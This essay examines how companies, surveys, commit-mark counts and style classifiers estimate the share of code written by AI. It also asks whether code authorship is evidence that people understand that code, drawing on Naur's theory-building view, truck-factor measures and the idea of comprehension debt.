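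Under rules like these, code counts as human-written unless the system recognises it as AI-written. Anthropic calls its dashboard figures "deliberately conservative" for this reason. A company that measures only one of the four AI tools its staff use will see a share that is much too low.

Keystroke records make the problem easier but don't solve it. Google logs its engineers' editing in great detail, but the logs that Nguyen and colleagues used did not record whether text was typed, pasted or inserted by a completion. They had to infer pastes from blocks of text that appeared all at once. They checked about 200 of the resulting examples by hand, and more than 80% looked plausible.

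#### Code that people edit

Engineers often accept a suggestion because it is nearly right and then correct it. Nguyen and colleagues found that engineers accepted Smart Paste's suggestions more often over time, although the model stayed the same, because they had learned that adjusting an imperfect suggestion was faster than fixing the pasted code themselves. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) measures what remains of each completion after such edits, but most published shares are calculated less precisely.

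Cognition comes closest. It compares bytes (in code, nearly the same as characters) when the programmer commits:

bytes from accepted AI results ÷ (bytes from accepted AI results + bytes typed by the developer)

If a developer deletes half of what the AI wrote before committing, the deleted half doesn't count, and anything she types over the rest counts as hers. Cognition measures only within the current session, so it does not adjust the figure if she rewrites the AI's code a week later.

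These rules are a poor record of whether anybody has read the code. An engineer might study an agent's 200-line change for an hour, come to understand all of it, and correct two lines. Anthropic's dashboard would still credit Claude with nearly all of the change. In Cursor, an automatic code formatter can change a line enough to break its signature. The line then moves to "Other" and the AI-written share falls, although no person has looked at the line.

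#### What counts as accepting

Agents usually lack the clear moment of acceptance that completion tools have. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that the Copilot agent edits files repeatedly without asking for approval each time, so GitHub counts its edits separately from suggestions. In GitHub's sample data, the agent has added 2,342 lines and deleted 947, with zero acceptances.

When its agent Junie finishes a task, JetBrains counts all of Junie's lines as accepted and subtracts any that the user later rolls back. Lines can therefore count as accepted even if the programmer never opens the changed files.

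#### Deletions

Programmers improve software by removing code as well as adding it, but companies treat removals differently. Anthropic's dashboard counts only added lines. Cognition acknowledges that it has no good way to capture the value of deleting old code. JetBrains counts both the lines an agent adds and those it deletes when calculating how much the agent generated.

Cursor records additions and deletions separately, and AI's share of the code depends on which are counted. The sample commit in Cursor's documentation adds 120 lines, 90 of them written by AI, and deletes 30, 15 of them deleted by AI. AI's share is 75% of the additions, 50% of the deletions and 70% of the two together. The difference would be larger in a week when an agent deleted thousands of lines of unused code. Those deletions would raise a share that counts them, but they would leave the team with less code to understand.

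#### Mixed authorship

Git AI, a tool that records which agent wrote which lines, counts lines of mixed origin separately. Its sample output lists 76 lines added by AI, 28 by people and 5 mixed. Counting the mixed lines as AI-written rather than human-written would raise the AI share by about five points, so they matter little in a sample like this one.

Mixed authorship is a larger problem when a person and an AI divide a task between them. Cognition warns that AI tends to write the simpler, repetitive code, while the few per cent that developers type is more likely to be the core logic. It says repetitive code is commonly ten to a hundred times longer than the logic it supports. If an engineer types the 20 lines that decide when a customer may have a refund, and AI writes 380 lines that display the form, check the entries and save them to a database, AI's share is 95%, but the engineer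 understands the part that matters most. If she gives the refund rules to an agent as well, the share rises by only five points, to 100%, while her understanding may fall by much more.

Cognition's observation weakens the case for treating a high share as a sign of lost understanding, especially for code from completion tools, where a person still builds the program piece by piece. The observation is weaker evidence about agents, because companies increasingly give them whole tasks. Cognition sells the tool it describes and doesn't publish figures on which kind of code its users type themselves.

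### When the formula changes

A company can also change its formula without renaming the percentage. Until June 2025, Cognition counted completions as AI-written but left out edits by Windsurf's agent, Cascade, because it could not track them. On 12 June it began to include them, and customers' figures rose "dramatically overnight".

If a programmer types 100 bytes, accepts 70 from completions and accepts another 1,500 from the agent, AI's share of her code is 41% without the agent's work and 94% with it. These are close to two of Cognition's own figures, 94% for its staff's code overall and 41% for the code they write with tools that have no agent. Cognition told customers to expect shares above 85% under the new formula, which counts the agent's work. Most had previously seen between 30% and 50%. The new formula was arguably better, since the old one left out most of the AI's work. But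 on a chart that combined the two sets of numbers, the change of formula would look like a jump in AI use in the second week of June.

Cursor also revised past figures. In a thread on its user forum, *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, a customer wrote that his AI share for October 2025 had changed on the dashboard from 18% to about 40%. According to a reply, Cursor had refined the calculation over time, so the figure for a given period could change, and filters and automatic formatting could also affect it. The customer then said his team's share was about 80%, which he found "almost unbelievable" next to the figures he had seen for Google and Microsoft, and asked how Cursor treated merged branches and lock files.

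He at least had an old number to compare with the new one. Investors who hear a percentage on an earnings call can't recalculate last year's figure under this year's rule, so they can't tell how much of a rise comes from agents writing more code and how much from the company counting more of the agents' code.

### New code and the whole codebase

Google's figures are for new code, but people often repeat them as figures for all of its code. The headline of McKenna's October 2024 article was that AI wrote over 25% of "Google's code", though McKenna wrote in the text that the figure was for new code. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, got the 2026 figure right but described the 2024 one as a quarter of Google's code.

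AI's share of a company's new code can be much larger than its share of all the company's code. Suppose a company has 10 million lines of code from before it used AI. Over a year it adds 1 million lines, and AI writes 75% of them. AI has then written 750,000 of the company's 11 million lines, which is less than 7%.

If the company keeps adding a million lines a year, with the same share written by AI, and never deletes anything, AI's part of the whole codebase reaches half only after 20 years. It grows much faster if AI also makes the company produce more. If the company's output rose eightfold, like that of Anthropic's typical engineer, to 8 million lines a year, and AI wrote 80% of them, AI would have written 36% of the codebase after one year and 49% after two. The annual share can therefore be the same for a codebase that AI has barely touched and one that will soon be mostly AI's work.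 Telling them apart requires knowing the size of the old codebase and how fast the company is adding to it.

This arithmetic also makes it hard to take literally Nadella's guess of 20 to 30% for the code in Microsoft's repositories. Suppose AI wrote 30% of all new code from the day Microsoft adopted it. AI's share of an old codebase would reach 25% only after the company had added five new lines for every old one. That could happen in a young project, but hardly across a company that has been writing software since 1975. Nadella may have been thinking of new projects or new code, or of code that ordinary programs had generated.

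After the imaginary company's first year with AI, 93% of its 11 million lines of code either predate AI or were written by people. Some of the authors will have left, and others will have forgotten how their code works. A team could therefore have serious trouble understanding its codebase even if AI wrote less than 7% of it, and most of that trouble would predate its AI tools.

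## Estimates from outside: surveys, commit labels and classifiers

People without access to a company's logs can estimate AI's share of new code by asking programmers, counting the marks that coding agents leave in public code, or training software to tell AI-written code from human code by its style. For 2026, these estimates range from about 20% to 56%, while Google reports 75% and Anthropic more than 80%.

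### Asking developers

DX, which sells tools for measuring software teams, asks developers every quarter how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote (Reock, 2026, *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*). Across more than 500 organisations, the average rose from 22% in the last quarter of 2025 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026. DX counts code as AI-authored only if people merged it without major rewrites, so heavily corrected AI code counts as human-written.

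For April to June 2026, DX reported a share of 52.7%, nearly double the previous quarter's figure. Reock had suggested that the earlier share was low because most teams had not yet adapted to the much stronger models of late 2025, and a sudden rise fits that explanation. The sample had also changed, to a little over 400 companies, which may also have moved the average. According to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, developers whose agents work on their own may give too low a share when surveyed, and those who think AI use counts towards their performance rating may give too high a share.

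Sonar's 42% also includes code that AI only "significantly assisted". According to its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar surveyed people who had used AI at work in the past year, and 979 of the 1,149 respondents answered this question in October 2025. They also gave figures for earlier years, so the reported rise from 6% in 2023 depends on their memory of two years earlier.

DX's figure for early 2026 (27.4%) is lower than Sonar's for 2025 (42%), although AI use was growing fast. Sonar's figure covers only AI users, but that explains little of the gap, because even the developers in DX's survey who used AI every day reported 30.8%. The wording of the questions probably matters more. If a developer drafts a function with AI and then rewrites half of it, the function counts toward Sonar's figure but arguably not toward DX's.

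JetBrains avoided some of this ambiguity by asking about three kinds of code separately. Between May and July 2026, it asked more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). On average, they said agents had fully generated 47% of it, they had written 38% with some AI assistance, and they had written 27% without any.

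These shares add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges instead of exact numbers. A developer whose true shares are 82%, 9% and 9% ticks "81%–99%" once and "1%–20%" twice. JetBrains then uses the middle of each range, which gives 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, or 111% in total. JetBrains also excluded answers that could not add up to nearly 100%.

The average hides very different ways of working. JetBrains sorted its respondents into three groups:

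- About 31% leave most of the writing to agents, which generate 84% of their code on average.
- About 47% mix agents, assistance and typing, and agents generate 40% of their code.
- About 23% still type most of their code, and agents generate some 10% of it.

Other surveys give similar results. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that 7,258 web developers put AI's share at 56% in 2026, up from 28% the year before. Managers gave higher estimates in a survey for the software company New Relic, described by EconoTimes. Of 200 American technology managers, 67% said that AI generated or significantly refactored between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code. All of them worked at larger companies that already used AI for software.

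Unlike company logs, surveys can include code that developers paste in from their own ChatGPT accounts. Sonar found that 35% of developers used AI tools through personal accounts, which an employer's dashboard cannot track.

#### How well people judge their own use of AI

Few developers track which lines AI wrote, so their survey answers are guesses. The best-known evidence that they misjudge AI's effect on their work concerns time, and the tools tested are now old. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. It randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer (uncertainty range 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

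METR then started a second trial with newer tools but concluded in February that it could not get a reliable estimate from it (METR, 2026). Developers from the original group finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. The trial lost some developers who would no longer work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected it to speed up most. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher for these developers and tasks. It also notes that many developers were running agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

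The 2025 result doesn't establish whether developers would overstate or understate AI's share of their code. The share is probably easier to estimate when it is close to 0% or 100%, since somebody who has typed no code for a month knows it. Between those extremes, a developer running four agents in parallel can't judge their line counts any better than the time they save her. Reporting on its own survey in May 2026, METR called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence and said the most severe problem was that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. An average of 47% is good evidence that agents write a large part of professional code, but the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 47% from 53%.

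### Counting the marks that agents leave

Many coding agents leave marks that identify their work. Claude Code normally adds a line to its commit messages that names Claude as co-author. Other agents have their own GitHub accounts, or work on branches (separate lines of development) whose names begin with the tool's name. Anyone can count these marks in public repositories without surveying programmers.

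The number of commits attributed to AI depends heavily on which marks one looks for. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to October 2025. A search for the agent's own account, the method most earlier studies used, finds only 28,154 of them. OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but almost absent from commits, while Claude Code was the largest by commits in that comparison but almost absent from pull requests. Some widely used tools hardly appear in either. They found settings files for GitHub Copilot in 92,276 projects, yet Copilot had left a mark in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

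A mark can also disappear when somebody merges the code. Many teams "squash" a pull request, replacing all its commits with a single new one. If an agent signed nine of ten commits, the new commit may carry none of the signatures. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's public repository for Codex squashes each merged pull request into one commit on the main branch.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted marks in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that do prominent work on AI. They calculated what share of all merged lines belonged to pull requests with a visible AI mark:

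- none in the first quarter of 2024
- 2.7% in the last quarter of 2025
- 11.1% in the first quarter of 2026
- 20.6% in the second quarter of 2026

Programmers were already using code completion and chat in early 2024, so the zero shows how much AI use this method misses. Completions leave no mark, and by default neither does Codex when a developer runs it from the command line. Bodkin and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds.

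Two features of the study, by contrast, tend to raise its estimate of the AI share. A single signed commit is enough for every line of a pull request to count as AI-written, including lines that a person typed. Bodkin and colleagues also left out organisations whose repositories showed almost no AI marks, because they suspected that internal tools were hiding the marks. That is reasonable, but it also excludes any organisation that really does use little AI. Both effects are probably small compared with the effect of unmarked code.

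The most recent counts are higher. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found signs of a coding agent in 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests at the end of October 2026, and nearly all of those signs came from Claude Code. In a broader count of that month's pull requests in 32 programming languages, the share was 30.1%. It ranged from 16.3% for Vue, which programmers use to build web pages, to 42.6% for Apple's language Swift.

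Trends in these counts can mislead, because the counts change when a company changes how its tool signs commits. Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026 and then roughly a million a month through the spring, according to Amplifying. Anyone counting signatures would have seen a huge rise in the use of Cursor, but many of its users had already been using it without leaving a signature. Commits are also a poor unit for comparing agents, since some agents make dozens for a task that others finish in two.

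### Recognising AI by its style

Classifiers can identify AI-written code without a signature. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained one to recognise AI-written functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) in the programming language Python. They trained it on pairs of similar functions, one written by a person and one by AI. To make the pairs, they took about 4,000 functions written by people, many from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. They had one AI model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description alone.

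When the classifier scored one AI-written function and one human-written function that it had not seen in training, it gave the AI-written one the higher score about 96% of the time. Daniotti and colleagues ran it on 31 million functions from public code on GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of new Python functions by American developers at the end of 2024. In the version published in *Science*, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the estimate is 29%. The estimate for 2022 was around 5%, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary from the Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work.

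#### Correcting for mistakes

A classifier sometimes flags human code as AI's and sometimes misses AI code, so the share it flags is not the share AI wrote. Let *y* be the true AI-written share, *t* the proportion of AI-written functions that the classifier flags, and *f* the proportion of human functions that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = *t* × *y* + *f* × (1 − *y*),

and solving for *y* gives

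*y* = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*).

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and 10% of human-written ones (invented numbers), and it flags 34% of the functions on GitHub. The corrected share is (34 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 30%.

Daniotti and colleagues estimated *t* and *f* from functions whose origin they knew, so the correction works only if code on GitHub resembles those functions. If people's style has drifted and the classifier now flags 20% of human functions instead of 10%, the same 34% corresponds to a true share of 14 ÷ 70, or 20%. To reduce this risk, the team included some human functions from 2022 and 2024 in the training data. All their AI-written examples came from three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-4o mini, and the agents of 2026 are unlikely to write like those models.

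Less specialised detectors can fail completely. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) reports tests of several on real projects. The flagged share of the code in go-github, a widely used library, fell from 82% in 2021 to 70% in 2025, and in another library, Guava, it fell from 57% to 38%. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021 and Copilot had only just reached its first testers, so people must have written almost all the code flagged that year. The correction does not fix these results, because if the false-alarm rate for go-github is 82%, the formula gives a negative AI-written share for 2025.

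#### Code by both people and AI

Daniotti and colleagues looked only at functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. This leaves out most small edits to existing code, which are a large part of a programmer's work and are much harder to classify.

*From Tokens to Files* (2026) gives two reasons why AI-written code is hard to detect in a file that a person also worked on. A detector that scores a whole file averages ten AI-written lines with the ninety that a person wrote, so the evidence gets weaker as AI's share of the file gets smaller. The ten lines are also harder to recognise, because a model adding to existing code copies its names and layout. If a programmer calls her variables `qty` and `cust`, the AI will use those names too. The paper's method therefore uses two versions of a model, one trained on AI-written files and one on human-written files, to look for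 AI-written passages within a file.

Wider tests suggest that the problem is far from solved. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors performed "far below practical usability" on code of mixed origin and on languages and kinds of program they had not met in training. The differences that detectors look for may also be slight. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code that developers had labelled as AI-generated in a comment with older code from the same projects. On more than 50 measures, the two differed much less than laboratory studies had suggested. Mao and colleagues consider it "difficult if not impossible" to separate purely AI-generated code from mixed code in a complex project.

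The 29% figure is therefore a careful estimate for whole new Python functions in public projects at the end of 2024. No equally careful classifier study covers the period since agents became common.

### Why AI developers report more

| Source | Period | What counts as AI's | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | end of 2024 | new Python functions by American developers on GitHub | 29% |
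| Sonar | 2025 | code that AI generated or significantly assisted | 42% |
| Reock | early 2026 | merged code without major human rewrites | 27.4% |
| DX | April to June 2026 | merged code without major human rewrites | 52.7% |
| JetBrains | May to July 2026 | code that agents fully generated | 47% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | April to June 2026 | merged lines in pull requests with an AI mark | 20.6% |
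| Amplifying | late October 2026 | pull requests with an agent's mark | 21% |

Outside estimates have not always been far below the companies' own. Daniotti and colleagues noted that their figure for the end of 2024 was close to what Google and Microsoft were reporting, although that may be a coincidence, since they counted functions in public Python code. In autumn 2025, Sonar's figure was 42% and Google's was 50%. By mid-2026, the shares found by the DX and JetBrains surveys were 20 to 35 points below those Google and Anthropic had announced.

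Different definitions could explain most of that gap. The three answers in JetBrains' survey, scaled to add up to 100%, are 42% written by agents, 34% with some assistance and 24% by hand. If AI wrote half of the assisted code, its total share is 59%. If a company counts all assisted code as AI-generated, the share is 76%, almost exactly Google's figure. Anthropic credits Claude line by line, so different definitions explain its 80% less well.

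The averages are also weighted differently. JetBrains gives every developer equal weight, while a company that divides AI's lines by all lines gives more weight to people who produce more. Suppose the developers who rely mostly on agents produce four times as much code as those who type most of theirs, and the middle group produces twice as much. Agents' share of all lines would then be about 60%, although developers' reports would still average 47%.

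The make-up of the survey samples probably matters less, though region matters more than programming language. Among JetBrains' respondents, agents' average share of code was 54 to 55% for those who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript and 48 to 51% for those who mainly use Java or Python, so a different mix of languages would move the result by only a few points. About a third of developers in China, Japan and South Korea have agents generate over 80% of their code, compared with 16% in Europe.

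There is also some evidence that part of the gap reflects real differences in how much people use AI. Developers whose main tool is Cursor reported that agents wrote 58% of their code, 11 points above the general average. Among those who mainly use Codex, 42% said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code, against 22% of all developers. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI work with their own companies' agents every day, so they should be at least as far above the average. The evidence supports only a rough division of the 30 points between JetBrains' 47% and the companies' figures, with about half due to definition and averaging, ten or more to heavier use of AI, and the rest to the sample.

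The commit labels differ more from the companies' figures, by nearly 60 points. Bodkin and colleagues found marks on 20.6% of merged lines, while in the same quarter developers told DX that AI had written 52.7% of their merged code. The two groups are not the same, but the 32-point difference gives some idea of how much AI-written code carries no mark. The rest of the gap has the same causes as the gap for the surveys. Public projects also accept code from many outside contributors, who may use AI less than a company's own engineers.

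None of these methods measures whether people understand the code. Surveys collect people's reports of where code came from, commit labels record which tool was used, and classifiers detect style. DX's definition comes nearest because it depends on whether people made major changes before merging, and someone who rewrites code has usually read it. It doesn't show whether people who merge AI code unchanged have read it.

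## Why authorship might, or might not, show understanding

Even a careful estimate of the share of code written by AI describes only where the code came from. It is evidence about understanding only if writing code is linked to understanding it. Programmers assumed this link for decades, and the best-known argument for it is forty years old.

### Programming as building a theory

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that a programmer mainly produces knowledge in her own head, and that the program text and its documentation are by-products. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For a payroll program, this includes knowing which real-world rule each part carries out and why that part is written the way it is.

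In one of the two cases Naur drew on, a team had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can carry out. Another team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the full program text, extensive design notes and the original team's advice. But in several of its main proposals, the second team ignored features that the notes discussed at length and added patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The original team saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original team's help. After about ten years the old structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

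The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factory production. A group of programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked with it full time since the design stage, and needed little more than the annotated program text and their own knowledge. The people who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

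These cases are good evidence that documents alone did not convey the theory, but weaker evidence that people must write code to understand it. The experts in the factory case were installers and fault-finders, and their advantage may have come from years of close contact with the system. Naur also thought that newcomers could acquire a theory by working alongside people who already had it. By his account, an engineer could build a theory without writing any code, by working out how payment by instalments should behave, arguing through the design with an agent and checking the result against that design.

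Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program may keep running and giving useful results, and people notice the problem only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. If an agent writes a program and nobody studies it, the program is dead in this sense from the day it is merged.

Naur went further and said nobody can rebuild a theory from documentation alone. If so, a reviewer who only reads an agent's code could never fully understand it. That is hard to believe of a forty-line function, and Naur was writing about large programs. He had no controlled experiment to support the claim, although he criticised advocates of programming methods for lacking such experiments.

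### Measuring knowledge by authorship

A manager who wants to know who understands a file can't inspect anyone's theory, but she can look up who changed the file. Researchers turned this into formulas that rest on the authorship inference. One of the most widely used, the degree of authorship, comes from Thomas Fritz and colleagues:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × *FA* + 0.164 × *DL* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *AC*)

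*FA* is 1 if the person created the file and 0 if not, *DL* is the number of changes she has made to it, and *AC* is the number of changes other people have made. Creating a file counts as much as six or seven later changes. Because of the logarithm, a colleague's first change lowers the score more than his tenth.

To calculate a truck factor, a program uses scores like these to decide who counts as an expert on each file. It then removes the person who is an expert on the most files, then the next, and stops when more than half of the files have no expert left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

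Cury, Avelino and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Source Code File Experts*, checked how well such measures match what developers say they know. They asked developers from 111 popular open-source projects and two projects at the telecoms company Ericsson to rate their knowledge of particular files from 1 to 5. All the measures correlated weakly with these ratings. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.33 for having created the file, 0.31 for the number of lines added, and 0.20 for the number of commits, the most common measure in earlier research. Developers also reported knowing less about a file the longer ago they had last changed it.

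They then used the degree of authorship to pick out experts, meaning people who had rated themselves 4 or 5. In the open-source projects, at the setting with the best overall result, the formula found 97% of the experts. But only 55% of the people it picked were experts, compared with 54% of the whole sample, so calling everybody an expert would have worked almost as well.

The test was hard because everyone in it had changed the file at some point. Authorship probably distinguishes these people from colleagues who have never opened the file much better than it distinguishes them from each other. The developers also rated their own knowledge, and only 7% of the open-source developers replied. Still, before agents existed, the record of who wrote a file was a poor guide to how well each of its authors knew it.

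### Does AI break the link?

Wheeler thinks that AI has made authorship, already a weak measure of understanding, a meaningless one. He argues that authorship used to imply understanding because somebody had to write the code, and writing anything non-trivial forced that person to understand it for at least a while. She might forget it later, or paste in a fragment she had never understood, but these were exceptions. When an agent writes a module, the person who merges it is no longer forced to understand it, and the entry in version control looks the same however well she does.

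The formula above can give a higher score to someone who has never read a file than to someone who has worked through it. Suppose Anna merges a new file that an agent wrote, without reading it. Ben later finds three faults in the file, works through the code and corrects each by hand. Anna has created the file and made one change, while others have made three, so her score is 4.11. Ben has made three changes and others one, so his is 3.56. A manager who relied on the formula would send a difficult question about the file to Anna.

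Some engineers may come close to Anna's position. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) quotes a junior engineer at a large technology company who called himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing his manager's instructions on to the AI. Version control would presumably list him as an author of the code.

One response is to give developers less credit for lines written by AI. Cury and Avelino (2025) simulated this in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*. From public files that contained links to ChatGPT conversations, they estimated that developers had copied 39% of the code on average. They then took 24 popular projects, removed 39% of each developer's added lines in between 10% and 50% of the files, and recalculated the truck factors. Of the 120 values, 86 fell, typically by two developers, and one rose. In the web framework Laravel, the truck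 factor fell from 212 to 173 when they adjusted half the files. In the database Redis, it fell from 33 to 30.

Cury and Avelino's simulation cannot establish that AI reduces knowledge, because they assumed that developers learn less from code they copy. It does show how much truck factors depend on that assumption.

Wheeler rejects all such corrections, including subtracting the agent's lines, giving more weight to careful reviews and ignoring hasty merges. He argues that a person with any given record may still understand everything or nothing, and that no weighting can recover information the record does not contain. For example, someone may have studied a module closely without ever changing it.

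This argument goes too far, because a measure can be useful even if every value is compatible with every outcome. Dark clouds don't always bring rain, but they still help people predict it. Authorship is a useful measure if people with a larger record of authorship still understand more on average. Wheeler doesn't measure whether they do. He presents the evidence he cites, such as METR's finding that developers misjudged their own speed, as corroboration and concedes that none of it directly tests the link between authorship and comprehension. The time a reviewer spends reading a change isn't really a fact about authorship either, so a company that records it has some evidence of understanding that a list of authors lacks.

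Wheeler predicts that in systems with a lot of AI-written code, a healthy truck factor will not protect teams when something unfamiliar breaks. If nobody understands the code, repairs will take longer, engineers will pass more problems up the hierarchy and more first fixes will fail. Nobody can run the full test without a measure of whole teams' comprehension, but researchers could already use truck factors and records of past failures to check whether truck factors still predict repairs as well as they did before. Wheeler says he would be wrong if they did.

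His argument also undermines the use of the AI-written share as a sign of lost understanding, because the share measures authorship. If authorship does not show whether a person understands a module, she may still understand one that an agent wrote. Wheeler accepts this, and says he does not claim that people understand AI-written code badly. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of how universities teach software engineering, likewise concludes that a person can delegate heavily to AI and still understand the result if she checks it, explains it and maintains it.

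Pessimists can still argue, more modestly, that writing code by hand used to guarantee a minimum of understanding and that merging an agent's code does not. Whether people reach that minimum now depends on what they choose or have time to do.

### Comprehension debt and its other names

Within about a year, several writers had named the resulting problem, borrowing the word "debt" from the programmer Ward Cunningham. He used it in 1992 for the long-term problems caused by releasing immature code quickly (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*). Jason Gorman applied the metaphor to understanding in a blog post in September 2025. By his definition, comprehension debt occurs when "teams produce code faster than they can understand it" (quoted by the blogger jduncan, 2025).

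Six months later, the engineer Addy Osmani took up the term in *Comprehension Debt* (2026), which describes a growing gap between the amount of code in a system and "how much of it any human being genuinely understands". He thinks this is more dangerous than Cunningham's kind of debt, which teams notice because it slows them down. Code that nobody understands can look tidy and pass every test.

"Cognitive debt" first referred to the weaker brain activity that Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues measured in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, helped extend the term to software teams. In a course she taught, student teams built products over a semester, and by the seventh or eighth week one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but the deeper problem was that none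 of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

The story is a vivid example of a lost theory in Naur's sense, but it is weak evidence about AI. Storey gives neither the share of the team's code that AI wrote nor a comparison with teams that worked without AI, and student projects were already falling apart in the eighth week long before 2022.

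*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes the loss of shared understanding from "intent debt", the failure to write down the goals and reasons behind a system. A team that has lost its understanding can recover it more easily if those reasons are written down. Storey also suggests that a team could have an agent rebuild a feature with a different design, now that code takes little effort to produce. This resembles Naur's advice to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh. Rebuilding helps only if people take part in the new design, because otherwise the team replaces one program it doesn't understand with another.

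Wheeler argues that the names for this debt ("epistemic debt" is another) are multiplying because nobody can yet measure a team's understanding, whereas people settled on one word for temperature once they had thermometers. But the definitions also differ in substance. By Osmani's, any unread code adds to the debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 blog posts, articles and other accounts, mostly by practitioners, defines the debt as the gap between the understanding available and the understanding that current or future work requires. If an agent writes a script to rename holiday photos and nobody reads it, the script adds to the debt by Osmani's definition, but not by the review's if no one will ever need to change it.

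The narrower definition is more useful because it ties the debt to harm. It also makes the debt harder to add up, since nobody knows in advance which code will need changing. A company's poor understanding of a module might never cause harm if the module runs untouched for ten years, but it might cause serious harm if the module breaks the week after its release.

### Other people's code

Engineers have always depended mostly on code written by other people. On a team of ten who contribute equally, each member writes only a tenth of the team's code. Storey points out that developers have also long used libraries (ready-made components) they did not fully grasp and copied solutions from the website Stack Overflow without understanding them. Software teams have nonetheless functioned for decades, so people must be able to understand code they did not write.

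When a colleague wrote the code, at least one person usually understood it, and the others could ask her. Naur's compiler team depended on such people. An agent can explain its code too, but it may be reconstructing the reasons from the code itself, and what it tells one engineer does not reach the rest of the team. In *Comprehension Trap*, a programmer's essay on old systems, Pacheco (2026) warns that when everyone on a team of eight consults AI privately, each ends up with a slightly different account of how the system works.

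Old systems present the same difficulty without AI. Pacheco notes that the people who built them have left and the documents are out of date, and he estimates that modernising them is therefore 80% comprehension and 20% typing. Teams can still work on such systems, which is evidence against Naur's claim that nobody can revive a program from its text. But they work slowly, and comprehension debt postpones that slowdown.

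A team can avoid the problem if the engineer who instructs the agent takes over the author's role and learns the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Storey recommends that at least one person fully understand every AI-generated change before its release. The effort this takes depends on the tool. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, studied the diaries of 207 students who used AI in group projects. One wrote that without understanding what ChatGPT had provided, "it would still be hard to integrate it". The student had to understand some of the pasted code to fit it into the program, a step that agents do themselves.

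### Nobody reads machine code

Processors run machine code, long sequences of simple numerical instructions that almost nobody writes by hand. Programmers write in languages such as Java or Python, and compilers or similar programs translate the result into machine code. Software has therefore written practically all the machine code in every product for decades, and hardly anyone calls this a crisis of understanding. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* to suggest that automation can strengthen people's control. Higher-level languages let developers build more complex software that still does roughly what they intended.

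On this view, English is the next programming language up, and engineers will read an agent's Python about as often as they now read machine code. Understanding can move from one level to another, as the comparison implies. A programmer who writes in Java can predict what her program will do, explain its design and change it safely without looking at the level below.

She can do this because the rules of Java fix what each statement means. A compiler chooses how to arrange the processor's instructions, but unless it has a fault, its choices do not change the results the language specifies. Chan and colleagues note that such faults are rare but can cause subtle problems.

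An instruction in English leaves far more open. Take "let customers pay in instalments". If a customer owes 100 euros in three parts, one payment has to be 33.34, and it could be the first or the last. If the second payment fails, the shop might try again the next day, cancel the order or send a reminder. If the customer returns one of two items after the first payment, the remaining instalments might shrink or their number might fall. The agent has to decide all of this, and the engineer may never learn that there were decisions to make. Osmani argues more generally that two engineers given the same specification will build systems that behave differently in many ways, without either being wrong.

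A compiler gives the same output every time and an AI model does not, but this difference matters less than people often suggest. Even if an agent always produced the same program from the same sentence, an engineer could not tell from the sentence what happens when the second payment fails.

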